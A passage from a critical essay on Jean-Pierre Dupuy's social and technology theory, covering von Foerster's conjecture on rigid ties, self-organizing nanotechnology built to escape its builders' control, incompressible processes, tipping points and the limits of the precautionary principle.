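Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy (1987) formalized and proved the conjecture in *Von-Foerster's conjecture*, published in the *International Journal of General Systems*. To study how the actions of many independent but interconnected agents contribute to the behaviour of the whole, they applied information theory to probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton is like the non-trivial machine above, except that its table contains probabilities. In state I, for instance, input A might take it to state II 70% of the time and leave it in state I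 otherwise.

Information theory suits the problem because it can express both rigidity and a kind of influence in the same unit. A textbook inequality, which is not the theorem of 1987, gives some idea of how the two are connected. If W is the behaviour of the whole, then

I(Xᵢ ; W | X₋ᵢ) ≤ H(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ)

The left side is how much an observer who already knows what all the others do learns about the whole from person i's behaviour. The right side is the uncertainty about person i, used above to measure how loose the ties are. If the observer can already work out what person i does from the others' behaviour, then observing person i adds no information about the whole.

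But revealing something is different from causing it. Suppose that two of the three voters always copy the third. These ties are perfectly rigid by von Foerster's definition, since anyone who knows two of the votes knows the remaining one. An observer who knows the followers' votes learns nothing more from the leader's, yet the leader decides every outcome and has no reason to find the group alien. The conjecture as von Foerster worded it therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that the ties constrain every member. Any proof has to exclude the leader or define influence so that the leader has none. These assumptions matter particularly when applying the result to societies, which tend to have leaders.

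### A market for unknown songs

Chavalarias believes that experiments have since confirmed the conjecture. In a study published in *Science* in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up an artificial music market in which more than 14,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants could not see what others had downloaded. Others saw how many times each song had been downloaded, and some of this second group also saw the songs ranked by that number. Several separate groups used each version.

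The more participants knew about one another's choices, the more they agreed within a group. But it became harder to predict in advance which songs would succeed, because different groups turned different songs into hits. Ormerod and Glass reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that, under strong social influence, a small part of the download history was enough to predict the rest.

This fits von Foerster's remarks about the outside observer fairly well, though the observer has to see how things begin. It is weaker evidence about the members. The results Chavalarias reports measure the success of songs, not how much difference one participant made or whether anybody felt powerless. The early downloaders may even have gained influence, as the early draws do in Pólya's urn. If so, the conjecture describes the people who arrive late, when there is already a chart to follow.

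### Alienation in industrial society

Dupuy called the effect "alienation". It gave him a mechanism for a complaint he had already taken from Illich, that large institutions take away people's capacity to run their own lives. Illich attributed this loss to scale, whereas the conjecture attributes it to the ties between people. On this account, an industrial society can escape everyone's control even though no class or government has seized it, because people respond to one another in such standard ways that no single response makes a difference. The cure would be more room for people to act in ways that others' behaviour doesn't already determine, rather than new leaders.

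The theorem can't establish that this happened to industrial societies. To apply it to a school system or a hospital, somebody would have to check that the people there meet its assumptions and find a way to measure how rigid their ties are.

A rival explanation for this powerlessness is the number of people. If 101 people vote by tossing coins, their ties are as loose as possible, but one person's vote still decides the outcome only about 8% of the time. If each of them instead repeats the last majority with probability 0.6, the figure drops to about 1%. Rigidity therefore reduces a person's influence, but in a country of millions that influence would be very small even without it. Scale, which Illich emphasized, may explain more of the powerlessness than the conjecture does.

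Muniesa finds something "nastily robotic" in this way of thinking. He borrows an example from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, who pointed out that by the rules of information theory the string "qxvy/zz2j" contains more information than the word "Mississippi", which has only four different letters. The three-voter example has the same defect. Its most influential voters are the ones who might as well toss a coin, and nothing in it distinguishes them from people who think hard about each vote and reach conclusions nobody could have predicted. Dupuy is presumably concerned with the thoughtful people.

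Low influence is also different from *feeling* alienated, and here Dupuy and Illich took different approaches. According to *Reflexiones sobre el concepto de contra-productividad*, Illich had once seen two ways to make his case against industrial institutions. He could build a mathematical theory, which one of France's best mathematical economists was ready to help with, or he could start from people's experience of compulsory schools, slow traffic and hospitals that make them ill. He chose to start from experience, and based his books on schooling, transport and medicine on it.

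A theorem about automata does not cover that experience. Orchestra players follow the score and one another closely, and anyone who knows the piece can predict what each will do next, but few violinists would call a symphony an alien force. Some managers, on the other hand, have considerable influence over their company and still feel that it controls them.

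## Technologies built to surprise their builders

Von Foerster's conjecture is about the people inside a system, but in 2004 Dupuy turned to the engineer outside it who built it. In March of that year, for a European Commission meeting on the risks of nanotechnology, he argued that some engineers now want to build things that organize themselves, and that whoever succeeds will lose control of the result. He then developed the argument with his colleague Alexei Grinbaum in "Living with uncertainty".

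His subject was the "NBIC convergence", the planned merger of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The US National Science Foundation had promoted it since 2002. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some engineers want to reproduce life, including its capacity to organize itself and become more complex.
2. Above a certain threshold, a structure is simpler than any description of what it does, so nobody can specify its behaviour first and then build something to match.
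3. No model of such a process is simpler than the process itself, so people have to run it to learn what it will do.
4. Complex systems absorb disturbances up to a tipping point and then change abruptly, and the warning comes too late.

Dupuy concludes that the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost control of the broom by mistake, needs updating because future engineers will lose control of their creations "by design".

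### Von Neumann's threshold

Dupuy starts the history of nanotechnology with a lecture that John von Neumann gave at Caltech in 1948. Histories usually start with a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined building substances atom by atom, but Dupuy objects that chemists have been rearranging atoms for two centuries, so this can't be what is new.

McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of idealized neurons can produce any behaviour that somebody can describe unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this remarkable but doubted it would help with the most complex behaviour. We can describe how to recognize a triangle of any size and in any position, but it may be hopeless to describe our general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of that ability might be a description of the network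 that has it.

An object is complex in von Neumann's sense when its structure is simpler to describe than its behaviour. Engineers normally begin with a function and look for a structure that performs it. With a complex object, they have to build the structure and see what it does. Von Neumann predicted that builders of automata would soon feel as helpless before their machines as people do before complex natural phenomena.

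Von Neumann conjectured that there is a threshold of organization below which automata can only become less organized and above which they can become more organized. According to Dupuy, he supposed that this is also the point at which a structure becomes simpler than a description of its behaviour. But reproduction, at least, doesn't require that kind of complexity. A short program can print a copy of its own text, and one sentence is enough to describe everything it does.

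Engineers also rarely need a complete description of a system. Even when a system is too complex to specify fully, they can still specify some of its behavior. Nobody could list everything a sheepdog will do in its life, but a breeder can ask for a dog that herds sheep without biting them and check whether a given dog does so.

Dupuy cites his own history of cybernetics for this account of von Neumann. The link to his social theory is much weaker. Dupuy and Grinbaum's bibliography lists nothing by von Foerster, Atlan or Varela, and their argument about complex machines doesn't use crowds or rigid ties. They come closest to second-order cybernetics when they treat society as an observer inside the system it observes. They cite Thomas Breuer's theorem that such an observer can never have full information about the system's state, and infer that society can't know for certain where technology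 will take it. As with the sheepdog, this leaves open how much society can know.

### Do engineers want to be surprised?

Dupuy expects future engineers to consider themselves successful when their creations surprise them. He argues that living things produce novelty, so a machine that never surprised its maker would lack an essential property of life.

Dupuy's evidence that anyone wants technologies that surprise their builders is rather weak. In the 2008 essay on Metanexus, he quotes Kevin Kelly's remark that "unless we can worry about a technology, it is not revolutionary enough". Dupuy calls Kelly an applied physicist, but Kelly is a journalist and the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Dupuy's other source, the science writer Damien Broderick, is hoping for more control when he hopes that nanosystems will skip evolution's "Darwinian wandering" and "leap straight to design success".

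Dupuy is aware of the conflict between control and self-organization. In his history of cybernetics, Wiener stands for the first and von Neumann for the second, and he thinks the cyberneticians never reconciled the two. He finds the same contradiction in nanotechnology. This is plausible, but it means that being surprised is at most half of what nanotechnologists want.

Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007), in *Nanomachine*, compare Dupuy's description with the machines that people were proposing and building. They contrast von Neumann's complex machines with "Cartesian" ones, in which each part has its own job and the designer understands the whole. The molecular factory imagined by Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous in 1986, is mostly Cartesian. It consists largely of rigid gears, levers and programmed assemblers, like an ordinary factory made very small. The exception is its tiny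 self-copying robots, which seem closer to the complex kind and inspired the "grey goo" scenario, in which they multiply out of control. When the public became alarmed, Drexler said that the factory didn't need these robots.

The laboratories offered Dupuy little more support. One group built a molecular "wheelbarrow" with a rotor and legs, and defined a molecular machine as a molecule that responds to its operator's orders. The wheelbarrow did not move as they predicted, because the molecule was too flexible and quantum fluctuations disturbed it. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet think identifying these obstacles was probably the most interesting result the group could have got. The builders learned from the surprise, but their aim had been to make a wheelbarrow that worked.

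Dupuy's own examples have the same problem. In 2003 IBM made memory chips using a polymer that arranges itself into a regular template. Researchers from DuPont, the University of Illinois and MIT used DNA to sort carbon nanotubes by diameter and electronic properties. A team in Israel used DNA as a scaffold to position the nanotubes in a transistor. In all three cases the molecules assembled themselves, like von Foerster's magnetized cubes, but the researchers chose them because they would assemble in a useful way, and IBM's engineers would presumably discard a memory chip that did something unexpected.

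Such self-assembly was already a large field, but few of its researchers described their work as self-organization. Sabine Maasen and Mario Kaiser counted 5,741 papers on self-assembly for 2005, of which 176, or about 3%, dealt with self-organization.

Dupuy and Grinbaum concede much of this. They write that most nanotechnology so far consists of new materials, whose main danger is that they may be toxic. But they reply that ideas can have effects even if nobody carries them out, and they quote a 2004 European Commission report for which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann was rapporteur. According to the report, the idea of converging technologies is likely to be productive even if researchers achieve only a small part of it.

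That seems right, since an unreachable goal can still determine which projects get money. But it changes the claim to one about what Dupuy and Grinbaum call, after Karl Popper, a "metaphysical research program", a set of untestable assumptions that guides scientists' work. Because the assumptions are untestable, a survey of laboratories can't refute them, and they can't show that anyone will actually lose control of a machine.

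### Running it to find out

A process is incompressible if no shorter model can predict it, so the only way to learn its outcome is to run it. Dupuy says that complex processes are unpredictable for this reason, and that no further research can make them predictable.

A row of black and white cells shows what this does and doesn't imply. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and start with a single black cell in an endless white row. At each step, a cell turns black if exactly one of these two statements is true:

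- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black.

Otherwise it turns white. The black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the middle soon looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps is to work through every step. Suppose no quicker method exists, so that the row is incompressible.

Some features of the pattern are easy to predict. It spreads by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it is exactly 2,000,001 cells wide, and both end cells are black. If a danger lay three million cells away, we would know without running the process that the pattern hadn't reached it. An incompressible process can have predictable limits, and safety often depends more on those limits than on the details.

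Dupuy also says that perfect knowledge of the initial conditions would not be enough to predict a complex process. He contrasts this with deterministic chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow quickly but perfect measurements would make prediction possible.

Anyone who knows the starting row of cells and the rule can calculate every later row. Incompressibility means that calculating a million steps of the process takes a million steps of calculation, but it doesn't determine how long each step takes. If the real row changes once a minute and a computer calculates a thousand steps a minute, the computer is 999 steps ahead after one minute. Dupuy's claim, as he states it, is therefore false of deterministic processes, though he would be right to say that perfect knowledge provides no shortcut.

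This weaker claim may still be bad news for real technologies. A living cell contains so many interacting molecules that a faithful simulation could easily run slower than the cell, and nobody knows the cell's starting state exactly. In practice, engineers would then have to run the process itself, but they can first run a copy in a sealed laboratory. They will learn something from the copy even if it differs from what they later release.

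### Tipping points

In Dupuy's account, surprise becomes dangerous because the same features that make complex systems robust also make them vulnerable. These systems can absorb a great deal of damage and adapt to it, but past a certain point they suddenly collapse or turn into something else, as water turns to ice. Usually nobody knows where that point is. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that a cost-benefit calculation is meaningless near that point, and that far from it the calculation can show only that all is well.

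This is independent of incompressibility. A very simple equation can have a tipping point:

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system and a is some outside condition. While a is positive, x can rest at √a, and it returns there after a small disturbance. When a falls below zero, x has no resting point and drops without limit.

In this equation, small disturbances die away at the rate 2√a. The rate falls from 2 when a is 1 to 0.2 when a is 0.01, so the system recovers more slowly as it nears collapse, and somebody who nudged it from time to time could notice the slowdown beforehand. This warning works only if a changes slowly and the observer watches the right quantity. A large enough shock can also make the system collapse while a is still positive. So Dupuy is right that some alarms come too late, but this isn't true of all complex systems.

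He also jokes that any engineer who gave an artificial system such a late alarm would be fired immediately. This is hard to reconcile with a future in which engineers build such systems on purpose.

### Surprise and loss of control

"By design" can mean two things. Engineers may intend a system to do things they haven't specified, or they may intend to have no power over what it does. Anyone who wants a self-organizing machine wants it to act without detailed instructions, but may still want to be able to turn it off. Von Foerster couldn't have said in advance which sculpture his cubes would form, but he could have stopped shaking the box. Dupuy clearly means the second, stronger claim, since he says in the Metanexus essay that "design" has come to signify "non-mastery and out-of-controlness".

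Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet draw on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon to resist this step. Simondon admired a turbine, invented by an engineer called Guimbal, with an electric generator that had to be small enough to fit inside a water pipe. The difficulty was keeping such a small generator cool. It sits in a casing full of oil, which lubricates it, passes its heat to the casing and keeps the water out. The water drives the turbine and carries the heat away. The faster the machine runs, the better it cools itself, but in the open air the heat would destroy it.

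According to Simondon, nobody could deduce such a machine from general principles, and it contains more than its inventor had in mind. Yet using the surroundings in this way gives people better control of the machine. The turbine isn't a perfect counterexample. It neither copies itself nor becomes more complex, so Dupuy could say that it falls below von Neumann's threshold. But it does show that an invention can go beyond what its inventor planned and still remain under the inventor's control.

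Dupuy relies heavily on Hannah Arendt, who in *The Human Condition* (1958) distinguished making, which follows a plan to a finished object, from action, which starts something whose outcome nobody can foresee. She thought modern scientists had begun to "act into nature" by starting processes that would never have happened without them, some of them irreversible. She quoted the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who said that basic research was what he did when he didn't know what he was doing.

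Dupuy thinks Hannah Arendt foresaw the converging technologies very accurately. But she traces the change back to the first scientific experiments, long before anyone built complex machines, and the scientists she describes aren't trying to lose control. The settlers who released rabbits in Australia fit her account well. They knew how rabbits behave, but they lost control because rabbits breed quickly and nobody could get them back.

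This suggests that living organisms are a much better case for Dupuy than nanotubes. In the Metanexus essay he turns to synthetic biology, whose leading researchers had met in Greenland in June 2007 and called for a worldwide effort to build biological components that don't exist in nature. They also proposed ethical rules for themselves, as the pioneers of biotechnology had done at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Dupuy says the Asilomar rules failed within a few years because of the momentum of technology and the greed of the market. If so, people can lose control of a technology for reasons unrelated to von Neumann's ideas.

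Dupuy's Stanford University faculty page, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, gives synthetic biology and human genome editing as examples of "runaway advanced technologies". Genome editing fits his argument less well, since people who edit a gene want one particular effect and regard any other as an error. His comments on artificial intelligence in the Metanexus essay make a different point, that it is paradoxical for cognitive scientists, who want to show that the mind is part of nature, to be led by a discipline that calls intelligence "artificial".

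### Why precaution is not enough

Under the precautionary principle in a French law of 1995, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, against grave and irreversible damage to the environment. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone can choose a proportionate response to damage of unknown size.

They also think the precautionary principle has lost its foundation. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight separated risk, where observed frequencies give the probabilities, from uncertainty, where nothing gives them. Precaution was meant for uncertainty. But in the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed how a person can assign subjective probabilities to anything, which turns precaution back into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

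Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment suggests that people don't think as Savage recommends. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black ones, and another holds twenty red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player chooses an urn, bets on a colour and draws a ball. By Savage's theory the unknown urn is at least as good, because the player can bet on whichever colour seems likelier. Ellsberg found that people preferred the urn whose mixture they knew. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people faced with an unprecedented event will avoid probabilities altogether and, if they can, do nothing. But this only describes how people behave, and Savage could answer that they would do better to follow his advice.

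Their cleverest objection is that the principle applies only when people know they are ignorant, so those who don't know it can't tell whether to apply it. That is true, but anyone Dupuy has convinced that complex systems are incompressible, with tipping points in unknown places, does know it and has good reason to take precautions. He is more persuasive when he attacks the assumption that research will eventually remove the uncertainty, because researchers sometimes discover complications that nobody had suspected.

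Dupuy thinks people often know that a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it, so he doesn't see uncertainty as the main obstacle. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued that modern technology obliges people to foresee its consequences, and Dupuy adds that complexity makes such foresight impossible. He hopes to escape this dilemma by treating the future as real and already fixed, so that people can take it seriously.

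The fixed point from Dupuy's social theory returns here. Suppose that a forecaster announces how many cars will use a motorway tomorrow, and that some drivers stay at home if the number is high. If the forecast is n, 12,000 − n/2 cars turn up. A forecast of 10,000 brings 7,000 cars, and a forecast of 6,000 brings 9,000. Only a forecast of 8,000, the fixed point, comes true. Projected time is a loop of this kind, in which the forecast and people's reactions to it must agree. Dupuy and Grinbaum want society to keep looking for forecasts of a future that is attractive enough to want and believable enough to make people bring it about. Forecasts of disaster are harder, because a warning that prevents the disaster turns out to be false. They answer that the disaster must stay written into the future with a tiny "weight" that is not a probability, but they don't explain clearly what else it could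 be.

Finding the figure of 8,000 required a formula for how drivers react. A forecaster without one could use each day's traffic as the next day's forecast, and would get 10,000, 7,000, 8,500, 7,750 and so on, gradually approaching 8,000. Dupuy and Grinbaum similarly insist that assessment must be "ongoing". This works well for traffic because the forecast can be corrected the next day. But if Dupuy is right about complex technologies, nobody has the formula for them, and an irreversible accident would leave no chance to correct the forecast.
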